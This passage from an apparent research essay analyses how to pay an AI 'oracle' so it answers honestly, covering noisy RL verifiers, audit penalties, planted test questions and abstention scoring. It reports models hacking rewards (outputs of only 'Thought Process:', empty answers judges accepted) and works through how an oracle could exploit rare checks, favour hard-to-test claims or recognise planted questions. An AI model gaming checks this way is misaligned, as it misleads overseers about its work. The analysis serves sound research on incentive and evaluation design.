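Their model predicts that the share of correct answers rises when J is positive, stays the same on average when J is zero, and falls when J is negative. Experiments with a small language model on Python tasks followed the same pattern. The theory treats false rejections and false acceptances as interchangeable, but their effects differed modestly in the experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the language model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. It scored 20.8 when there were no errors.

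Training can tolerate a good deal of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems while reversing the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score on 90 other problems was within 1 percentage point of the 89% reached with correct results, though given the uncertainty, the loss could have been nearly 3 points. With 30% reversed, the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. They also varied the rates of false passes and false failures separately, but could not tell which error was worse, because swapping the rates left the training signal essentially unchanged.

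The same study replaced the tests with language models that judged whether each program would pass. The highest score was 87% with a larger judge, 70% with a smaller one, and 90% when the tests were run. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the smaller judge's acceptances were wrong. The rewards it gave kept rising while the trained model's real performance fell. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the two differed in other ways, so this suggests but doesn't prove that false acceptances caused the decline.

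*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a language-model judge with a rule-based checker of mathematical answers. The table gives average scores, in percent, on six sets of problems.

| Model | Before training | Trained with rules | Trained with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
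| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 |

The judge produced worse results for all four models and left the Llama model worse than before training. False acceptances may not fully explain this. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, yet on one set of problems the judge rejected even more of them. According to Gupta and Joshi, it accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while the rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

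Egashira and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers and built specific errors into the checker. Gupta and Joshi summarise the results. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model got only 0.6% of sums right, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Models often found ways around false rejections. For example, when the checker rejected correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

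In these studies, false acceptance did the most damage when a model could learn what triggered it. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept answers that began like a line of reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs ended up consisting only of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training. A checker's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist exploitation during training.

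False acceptances do less harm when the model cannot learn to produce them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with ordinary programming tests that accept some wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow. Even so, close to half of the reward that stricter tests would have withheld went to programs with real bugs.

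False rejections are also a problem, because they deprive the model of rewards for correct work. To address this, *TinyV* (2025) had a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer. But rechecking also gives wrong answers another chance to pass, and they note that the study did not report how often the small model accepted one.

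## Penalties for a false yes that is caught

An asker who cannot check every yes can still check some and charge a penalty for any that prove false. Tax authorities do much the same when they audit a small share of returns. Whether this keeps an oracle honest depends on how the penalty compares with what a false yes earns when nobody checks it.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the asker checks each yes with probability q, and a check always reveals the truth. The oracle earns R for each yes unless a check shows it to be false, in which case the oracle loses F instead. It loses P for every no, correct or not, and answers only to maximize its average payment. The threshold for this scheme is derived from these assumptions rather than from observations of any real system.

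An oracle with belief p expects the following:

- from yes: R − (1 − p) × q × (R + F)
- from no: −P

The chance of a false yes that the asker catches is (1 − p) × q. Each one turns a gain of R into a loss of F, so it costs the oracle R + F. Yes therefore pays better than no when

G > (1 − p) × q × (R + F),

which gives a threshold of

1 − G / (q(R + F)).

This applies the general threshold rule to answers that the asker only sometimes checks. If the resulting threshold is negative, the oracle says yes to everything.

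Suppose R and P are both 10, so that G is 20, and the asker checks one yes in ten. A penalty of 190 gives a threshold of 0. An oracle that is certain the truth is no then loses 10 on average with either answer, and an oracle with any doubt still says yes. A threshold of 1/2 needs a penalty of 390, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 1,990. The table gives the penalty for other checking probabilities.

| Checking probability | F for a threshold of 0 | F for a threshold of 1/2 | F for a threshold of 0.9 |
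|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,990 | 3,990 | 19,990 |
| 10% | 190 | 390 | 1,990 |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 390 |
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 190 |

A small increase in the penalty can prevent many false positives. The earlier oracle, for example, answers 1,000 questions, with a belief of 0.9 on 200 of them, 0.3 on 300 and 0.02 on 500. With checks at 10% and a penalty of 190, it says yes to all of them and produces 720 false positives. A penalty of 200 raises the threshold to about 0.05, so the oracle stops saying yes to the 500 questions at 0.02 and produces 230 false positives. To stop it saying yes to the questions at 0.3 as well, the asker needs a penalty of about 276. Most of the benefit therefore comes just above the minimum penalty if the oracle's belief is usually close to 0 when the answer is no.

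### When an honest no already draws the heaviest penalty

Penalties usually have a ceiling. If the asker already gives an honest no the largest possible penalty, F equals P and R + F equals G. Saying yes then has the higher expected payoff whenever (1 − p) × q is less than 1, which is true if the oracle has any doubt that the truth is no or any chance of escaping a check. Only certain detection removes the gain from a false yes. Even then, an oracle that is sure the truth is no loses the same amount either way, so it has no incentive to say no.

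In Christiano's proof scheme, the asker destroys the oracle, which he calls a genie, whenever the filter reports no. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a reader called Jack suggested a second punishment "worse than death" for lying. Christiano replied that a genie without a proof cannot get the filter to report yes, whatever the genie says. This is true only if the filter never accepts a bad proof.

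The same problem can arise in training that gives a reward of 1 for a confirmed finding and 0 for everything else. An honest "I found nothing" and a false claim that fails the check both score 0, so F equals P and the model loses nothing by making the false claim.

Economists have studied a similar problem. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider someone with a single good to give away, such as a funding agency with one grant. Every applicant wants the grant and knows how much good he would do with it. The agency does not know this, but it can find out at a cost. It cannot charge or pay the applicants, so a liar it catches goes without the grant, just like an honest applicant who is turned down. In *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) credit the three economists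 with the first formal model of such problems.

In this model, the chance that an applicant is checked and wins must be at least his total chance of winning minus the chance of his weakest honest report, the one least likely to win. If his weakest honest report has no chance, the agency must check him every time before it gives him the grant. If his weakest honest report wins 30% of the time, a strong claim that wins 80% of the time needs a check in only 50% of cases. Giving honest weak claims a better chance therefore reduces checking, but it also means the agency sometimes gives the grant to a worse applicant.

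Ben-Porath and colleagues also let the agency fine liars. The agency can then check with probability 1/(1 + fine) where it previously had to check with certainty, with the fine measured in units of what the good is worth to the applicant. The same formula applies to the oracle if the fine is the extra penalty for a caught lie over an honest no, divided by the payment gap, or (F − P)/G. With F at 190, P at 10 and G at 20, the fine is 9 and the asker must check one yes in ten. The applicants in their model know their own worth, so the formula fits an oracle that is certain the truth is no. If the oracle is unsure, the asker needs more checks or a larger penalty.

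An asker can therefore reduce P instead of raising F. For a threshold of 1/2 with F at 390 and R at 10, she needs to check 10% of yeses if a no costs the system 10, 5% if a no costs it nothing, and 2.5% if a no earns it 5.

A principal sometimes has to reward a no. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies one who learns the truth only after awarding a prize and can then take back only part of it. A development agency, for example, may bar a dishonest contractor from future grants but fail to recover the money already spent. If a liar keeps 60% of the prize's value, the weakest candidate must have at least 60% of the strongest candidate's chance of winning, or he will exaggerate. If the principal picks whoever makes the highest claim, every candidate makes the highest possible claim and the winner is random, even though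 she penalizes lies afterwards.

Limited liability for the oracle might mean that the asker can withhold R but take nothing more, so F is zero. If R is 10 and the chance of a check is 10%, an oracle that is sure the truth is no expects 9 from a false yes. The asker must therefore pay at least 9 for an honest no. To set the threshold at 1/2, the asker must pay 9.5 for a no, almost as much as for a yes.

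### Rare checks with large penalties

Checks cost money, while a larger penalty may cost the asker nothing unless she has to impose it. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, makes the case for relying on penalties. He assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. If offenders respond only to the average punishment, the state can halve the chance of conviction and double the punishment without changing the number of offences, and spend less on police and courts. Taken to its limit, the argument implies a chance of conviction close to zero and an enormous fine.

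The oracle's threshold has the same property because it depends on q × (R + F). Checking 10% of yeses with a penalty of 390 gives the same threshold as checking 1% with a penalty of 3,990.

Attitudes to risk change this result. Becker shows that raising the punishment by a given percentage deters a risk-averse offender more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds for an offender who likes risk. He cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, and infers that offenders liked risk in the range observed. These estimates are from the 1960s and describe people, so they do not establish how an AI system would weigh a rare but severe penalty.

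For a risk-averse oracle, a rare but large penalty is harsher than it looks. Suppose an oracle has 5,000 points to lose and each halving of its points hurts it equally (logarithmic utility). If the asker checks 10% of yeses and the penalty is 390, the oracle's threshold for saying yes is about 0.52, close to the intended 1/2. If the asker checks 1% and the penalty is 3,990, the threshold rises to about 0.75, and the oracle stays silent about many claims it thinks are probably true. How much an oracle has to lose matters even if it cares only about its average payment. If such an oracle had only 400 points, a penalty of 3,990 could take only 400, and with checks at 1% it would say yes to everything.

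A model that learns by trial and error must receive a penalty before it can learn from it. If graders check 10% of its yeses, the chance that 100 false ones all go unchecked is less than 1 in 30,000. If they check 0.1%, that chance is about 90%. The average payment may be the same under both schemes, but under the second the model learns for long stretches that a false yes is safe. Becker measures a related inequality between offenders who escape and those who are punished. The standard deviation of punishments is 3 times their average when the chance of conviction is 10%, and about 32 times when it is 0.1%.

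He also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. A human checker might hesitate to declare a doubtful yes false when the penalty is 19,990, so raising F could lower the chance that a false yes is penalized.

Another weakness is that askers rarely check all kinds of claims equally often. Suppose the asker checks 20% of yeses about short programs and none about long ones, which comes to 10% overall if the two are equally common. With a penalty of 390, the oracle's threshold is 0.75 for short programs, but it says yes to every question about a long one. In the comments on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Vladimir Nesov similarly argued that a genie trying to avoid punishment would lie whenever it had a lie more believable than the truth. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that applicants can gain by making themselves harder to check. An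 oracle that can choose its claims or their wording has a similar reason to prefer claims that are hard to test.

The asker must also keep checking after the scheme has begun to work. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume that the principal can commit to her rules in advance. Without that commitment, an asker whose checks keep confirming the oracle's answers will be tempted to stop checking to save money, and an oracle that expects her to stop has no reason to answer honestly.

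### Penalties that grow with the offence

If every false yes carries the largest possible penalty, the penalty gives no extra reason to avoid the worst ones. Stigler (1974) makes this point about crime in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as murder, an attacker has nothing further to lose by killing his victim. If a thief will lose his hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take $5,000. Stigler calls the missing incentive marginal deterrence and concludes that expected penalties should increase with expected gains.

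An oracle that answers many questions at once can face the same flat penalty. Suppose it knows that the answer to all 20 questions in a batch is no. R and P are both 10, the asker checks each yes with probability 10%, and a caught false yes forfeits its reward. The oracle also loses a flat 390 if the asker catches one or more false yeses in the batch.

| False yeses in the batch | Gain over saying no | Expected cost of checks |
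|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 200 | 264 |
| 20 | 400 | 363 |

The oracle loses by risking one false yes but gains by risking 20, because after the first few, each additional false yes adds little to the expected penalty. The asker will probably catch the oracle anyway. If she instead charges 390 for every false yes she catches, 20 of them cost the oracle 800 on average, so it does best to answer no every time.

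The penalty must also increase with the payments. Suppose an important question carries a reward of 100 for yes and a punishment of 100 for no. With checks at 10%, a threshold of 1/2 now requires a penalty of 3,900. If the penalty stays at 390, the oracle says yes whatever it believes. Stigler expects the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously and punish them more heavily, and an asker can also check a larger share of the yeses that matter most to her.

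A single caught false yes is weak evidence that an oracle is lying, because an honest oracle that says yes only when its belief is 0.9 will still be wrong one time in ten. Stigler describes the choice of penalty as a problem of statistical inference, in which the state estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of his behaviour. Suppose the true answer is yes to 10% of an asker's questions. In 50 checked yeses, she should expect about 5 errors from the honest oracle and about 45 from one that says yes to everything. She could therefore keep the penalty for each error moderate and stop using an oracle that makes far more errors than its claimed confidence would explain.

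### What the payment gap buys

The simplest way to reduce false yeses is to shrink the payment gap, since a smaller G needs fewer checks and smaller penalties. But the gap also pays for searching, as it did for proofs. Suppose there is something to find, such as a security flaw, with probability m, a search finds an existing flaw with probability s, and each search costs the oracle k. It then searches rather than simply saying no only if

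m × s × G ≥ k.

An oracle that is certain there is no flaw says no only if G is at most q(R + F). Combining the two conditions gives a range for the gap:

k / (m × s) ≤ G ≤ q(R + F).

Suppose half of all programs contain a flaw, and a search costs 4 and finds 80% of existing flaws. G must then be at least 10. If R is 10, the penalty is 190 and the asker checks 10% of yeses, G can be at most 20. A gap of 20 meets both limits, but the oracle can do better by saying yes without searching. Its belief that the program has a flaw is then 0.5, and half of its yeses will be true.

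| What the oracle does | Average payment, F = 190 | Average payment, F = 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Says no without searching | −10 | −10 |
| Says yes without searching | 0 | −10 |
| Searches, and says yes only if it finds a flaw | −6 | −6 |

A penalty of 390 makes the honest search the best choice. In general, searching beats an unsearched yes only if

(1 − m × s) × G + k ≤ (1 − m) × q × (R + F).

If the asker adjusts G by changing P, so that R + F stays fixed, she can find a gap that meets both this condition and the one for beating an unsearched no only if

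k ≤ m × s × (1 − m) × q × (R + F).

With the numbers above, the most expensive search she can obtain costs 4 when the penalty is 190, 8 when it is 390 and 40 when it is 1,990. Searches are hardest to obtain when m is close to 0 or 1. If a flaw is very unlikely, a search seldom pays off, and if it is almost certain, the oracle can say yes without looking.

Even with a large penalty, the range of workable gaps can be empty. Suppose only 10% of programs contain a flaw, and a search costs 5 and finds 20% of existing flaws. The gap must then be at least 250 to make the search worthwhile. But with a penalty of 1,990, an R of 10 and a 10% chance of a check, the gap can be at most 200 if the oracle is to admit that it knows there is no flaw. No gap satisfies both conditions, so the asker must check more often, raise the penalty or find a cheaper search.

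She can also pay for the search by adding a bonus that the oracle receives only when a check confirms its yes. In the last example, she could keep the gap at 20 and add a bonus of 2,300. Since she checks 10% of yeses, the bonus is worth 230 on average for a true yes, which brings the value of a found flaw to the required 250. A false yes never earns the bonus. Saying yes without searching would lose the oracle about 147 on average, compared with 10 for an honest search or a simple no. She can therefore offer a large reward for confirmed results without giving the oracle much reason to bluff, as long as the checks are reliable.

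### When heavy penalties silence a true yes

Checks also make mistakes. Let a be the chance that a check wrongly rejects a true yes, and suppose for simplicity that checks still catch every false yes they examine. An oracle that is certain the answer is yes now expects R − a × q × (R + F) if it says so. It does no better than by saying no once a reaches

G / (q(R + F)).

Beyond that point the oracle never says yes, and an unsure oracle stops saying yes sooner. The threshold is now the previous one, 1 − G/(q(R + F)), divided by 1 − a. In the table, R and P are again 10 and the checking probability is 10%.

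| Penalty F | Threshold, no wrong rejections | Threshold, 5% wrong | Threshold, 10% wrong | Wrong-rejection rate that ends every yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 390 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 50% |
| 1,990 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 10% |

With a penalty of 1,990, an error rate of 10% is enough to make a fully informed oracle withhold every true yes. The oracle then produces no false positives, but the asker learns nothing from it. An asker who counts only false positives may think the scheme works, just as one who counts only missed cases would approve of an oracle that always says yes.

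Stigler argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. For the oracle, the expected cost of checks is q(R + F) for a false yes and a × q × (R + F) for a true one. The difference between these costs likewise shrinks as a rises, and at a = 1 the payments no longer distinguish a true yes from a false one.

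Block and Sidak argue in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake competitive behaviour for collusion, society should not rely on exorbitant penalties for price-fixing with only a minimal chance of enforcement. The oracle model supports part of this. If an oracle cares only about its average payment, its tolerance for wrong rejections depends on q × (R + F), so a rare large penalty is no more likely to keep it from reporting than a frequent small one with the same average. If the oracle is risk-averse, rarity matters, because even a tiny chance of a huge undeserved penalty may keep it from reporting something true.

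Rechecking rejected answers, as in *TinyV*, would help here. If two checkers each wrongly reject 10% of true yeses and their errors are independent, both will reject a given true yes only 1% of the time. At a penalty of 1,990, this lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.91, provided the second checker accepts no false yeses.

For wider checking errors, Ben-Porath and colleagues find that their scheme remains approximately optimal when checks are almost perfect. When checks are pure noise, the agency can do no better than choose the applicant who looked best beforehand. They leave the cases in between, which include many real checks, as a more complex problem.

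### Planted questions with known answers

An asker can raise q with little effort by mixing in questions that she can already answer. If the oracle cannot tell these planted questions from the others, it must treat every question as a possible test. Suppose 20% of the questions whose true answer is no are planted, and she checks 10% of yeses to the rest. Her chance of catching a false yes is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. With R and P at 10, a threshold of 1/2 needs a penalty of about 133 instead of 390, and a threshold of 0.9 needs about 704 instead of 1,990. The smaller penalties also do less damage if an oracle has to pay one undeservedly.

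Only planted questions whose true answer is no can expose a false yes. Such questions are hard to create in a search for flaws, because inserting a flaw into a program is easy but certifying that a program has none is much harder. Inserted flaws are still useful, because if the oracle stops reporting them after the penalty rises, the asker knows that she has made it too cautious.

The answer key may also be wrong. A program the asker has listed as safe could contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, and an oracle that finds it will be penalized for a correct and valuable answer. This is another form of wrong rejection, and it is most likely when the oracle is better at the task than the people who wrote the key. If the asker reviews the oracle's evidence before imposing a penalty, she can correct some of these errors and may learn of flaws she had missed.

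Planted questions lose most of their effect if the oracle can recognise them, perhaps because they are older or shorter than the others or copied from a public source. Suppose it recognises 18 of the 20 planted questions among every 100 whose true answer is no. It can answer those 18 honestly. Only 2 of the remaining 82 are planted, so the chance that she catches a given false yes among them falls from 28% to about 12%. The penalty of 133 is then too small to deter a false yes to any of these 82 questions, and the oracle says yes to all of them. Its record on the planted questions still looks good, because it answers 18 of the 20 correctly.

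Planted questions are hardest to disguise when the asker wants answers that no one has. She can plant arithmetic problems among other arithmetic problems, but she has no solved cases that resemble an open question in mathematics or an untested theory in biology. An oracle that can judge which questions she is unable to answer can infer that those questions aren't planted. If she has no other way to check its answers to them, q is zero and no penalty will deter a false yes.

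## Credit for "I don't know" and payment for stated probabilities

An oracle that can only answer yes or no must guess when it is unsure, however carefully the asker sets the penalties. The asker can instead let it abstain by answering "I don't know", or let it state the probability that the answer is yes. Either option helps only if the payments give the oracle a reason to use it.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

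Many tests of AI systems give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If an oracle's best answer has probability a of being right, answering scores a on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever a is above zero. On a yes/no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right. On an open question the chance can be much smaller, but guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, an oracle that knows nothing about someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

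*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the answerer believes. The four researchers, three of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, also reviewed ten widely used tests of language models. Only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its ten-point scale may still favor bluffing, because an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

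The same study compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers ran the test once without explaining the grading and once telling the models that only correct answers earn credit.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, grading not explained | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, grading not explained | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
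| GPT-5-mini, told only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models weren't told how they would be graded, o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini once the instructions encouraged guessing. GPT-5-mini answered about 62% more of the questions than before, but only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

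Grading partly explains why models keep guessing, but errors also arise earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Developers can reduce these errors by training the model to say "I don't know", but it may then rank lower under right-or-wrong grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty is not enough, and that the main accuracy tests must stop rewarding lucky guesses.

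### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Let L now stand for the penalty for a wrong answer, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability a of being right earns

a − (1 − a) × L

on average. This is positive, and so better than abstaining, when a is above

t = L / (1 + L).

This is the general threshold rule, with abstention in place of "no". Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which does not fit the formula.) Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

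The asker can get the same threshold by paying 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering pays more on average only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

The two versions differ when finding the answer takes effort. Suppose an oracle knows nothing about the answer at first, but can search at a cost k and find it with probability s. With a penalty for errors, searching is better than abstaining without a search if k is below s. With credit for abstaining, k must be below s(1 − t), because the oracle earns t even if it doesn't search. If s is 0.5 and t is 0.9, the highest cost at which searching is worthwhile falls from 0.5 to 0.05. An asker who gives credit for abstaining should therefore multiply all the payments by 1/(1 − t), or the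 oracle may abstain on questions it could have answered.

### Abstention on a yes/no question

With a penalty of 3, an oracle answering a yes/no question says yes when its belief p is above 0.75, says no when p is below 0.25, and abstains in between. It therefore says "I don't know" when asked whether a coin hidden under a cup landed heads. A penalty below 1 never makes it abstain, because the threshold is then below 0.5 and at least one of the two answers always clears it.

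Suppose the asker adds a bonus b for every yes, right or wrong. With a penalty of 3, the oracle's best strategy is as follows.

| Bonus for yes | Says no | Abstains | Says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 |
| 1 | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | p above 0.5 |
| 2 | p below 0.25 | never | p above 0.25 |
| 3 | p below 0.125 | never | p above 0.125 |
| 4 | never | never | always |

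A bonus of up to 2 changes abstentions to yeses but doesn't change any noes. A larger bonus also changes noes to yeses. At 4, an oracle that is certain the answer is no earns the same for yes as for no, and above 4 it says yes.

When the oracle could answer only yes or no, punishing no had the same effect as a bonus for yes. If the oracle can also abstain without penalty, it can avoid the deduction without saying yes. With a penalty of 3 for errors and a deduction of 1 for every no, the oracle never gains by saying no, so it abstains whenever p is below 0.75 and still says yes only above 0.75. The asker gets no additional false positives, but she can no longer tell "the claim is false" from "I don't know".

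This protection weakens if the asker also punishes "I don't know". If the penalty for abstaining is c, the threshold for answering falls to (L − c)/(1 + L). When L is 3, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5. An asker who wants to punish failure without encouraging guesses must therefore leave at least one honest answer unpunished.

### Telling models the penalty

A model can adjust to a penalty for errors only if it has information about it. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the penalty either stated in the question or left unstated. They also tried a consistency check in which the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

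The table gives average scores per question. When the penalty was unstated, both scores come from the same set of answers.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
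| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

When the penalty was not stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy (its score at L = 0). The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, which fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

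When the penalty was stated, the check improved every score. The improvement at L = 0 is partly due to the design, since the model was choosing between two answers and had no reason to abstain. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 also raised the scores of all four models, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models still answered too often when the penalty for errors was high. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The scores alone don't show whether the models misjudged how likely they were to be right or answered even when their own estimates favored abstaining.

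Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they use a model. A model that abstains well when the prompt states the penalty could still wrongly estimate how serious an error would be in an ordinary question.

### A public test that penalizes errors

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 questions in six fields. It rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and gives 0 for declining to answer. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The table shows the three highest scores in early 2026. The last two columns are estimates that assume the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

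| Model | Index | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | 16 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 14 | 46% | 32% | 21% |

Of the two Gemini models, the newer one answered slightly fewer questions correctly but scored twice as high because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

A later result shows the opposite pattern. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on this test, the highest of any model at the time, with a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. If these second-hand figures are correct, its index would be about 20, well below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

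### Training models to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods. TruthRL uses a fixed penalty of 1, which suits a confidence threshold of 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, because its developers argued that a single model has too little capacity to handle them all.

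Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a single model to handle every threshold. They picked a random t for each mathematics problem, stated it in the question, and penalized a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). But the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. As a result, it often got fewer answers right than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

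He and colleagues attribute much of this failure to how training adjusts rewards. The usual method subtracts the average for a group of answers from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are wrong and the other four are abstentions. At t = 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1 and 1. At t = 0.9 the rewards are −9 and 0, with an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are still −1 and 1, and the larger penalty has no effect. This happens in every group with only two different rewards, and groups with all three outcomes were rare.

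They fix this by leaving out the division. Large penalties then have their full effect on training, but they can also dominate it, since the penalty reaches 99 at t = 0.99. The researchers therefore trained only on thresholds up to 0.9 and gradually scaled the rewards down to 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. This scaling doesn't change the best answer at each threshold, but it does affect learning. When they used the smaller rewards from the start, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds.

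With the remedy, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to abstain more often when the stated threshold was higher. Across eight sets of questions, it abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. By these figures, wrong answers fell from about 26% to 10% of all questions, and correct answers fell from about 55% to 41%.

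The model's 81% accuracy is still below the requested 90%, so at that threshold it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A model with 30 billion parameters came closer, falling short of the requested accuracy on the pooled questions by an average of only 0.1 percentage points over ten thresholds.

Results on obscure facts were much worse. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger model got only 8% right when it had to answer. Its average score across the thresholds was −0.13, compared with −0.31 after ordinary training, but it would have scored 0 by always abstaining. Training reduced the guessing, but the model still failed to recognize most of what it did not know.

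### Paying for a stated probability

When the oracle abstains, the asker learns only that its belief fell in the middle range. If the oracle instead states its probability that the answer is yes, she can apply any threshold, or pass the number to someone with different stakes. She then needs to pay according to a proper scoring rule, which makes the average payment highest when the oracle states its real belief.

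The best-known example uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let r now be the probability the oracle states, and let v be 1 if the truth is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score is (r − v)², so a low score is good. The asker can turn it into a payment of

1 − (r − v)².

An oracle with belief p expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. Its expected loss is

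p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The oracle's report r does not affect p(1 − p). The other term, (r − p)², is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. The oracle therefore earns the most on average by reporting its actual belief, whatever the value of p.

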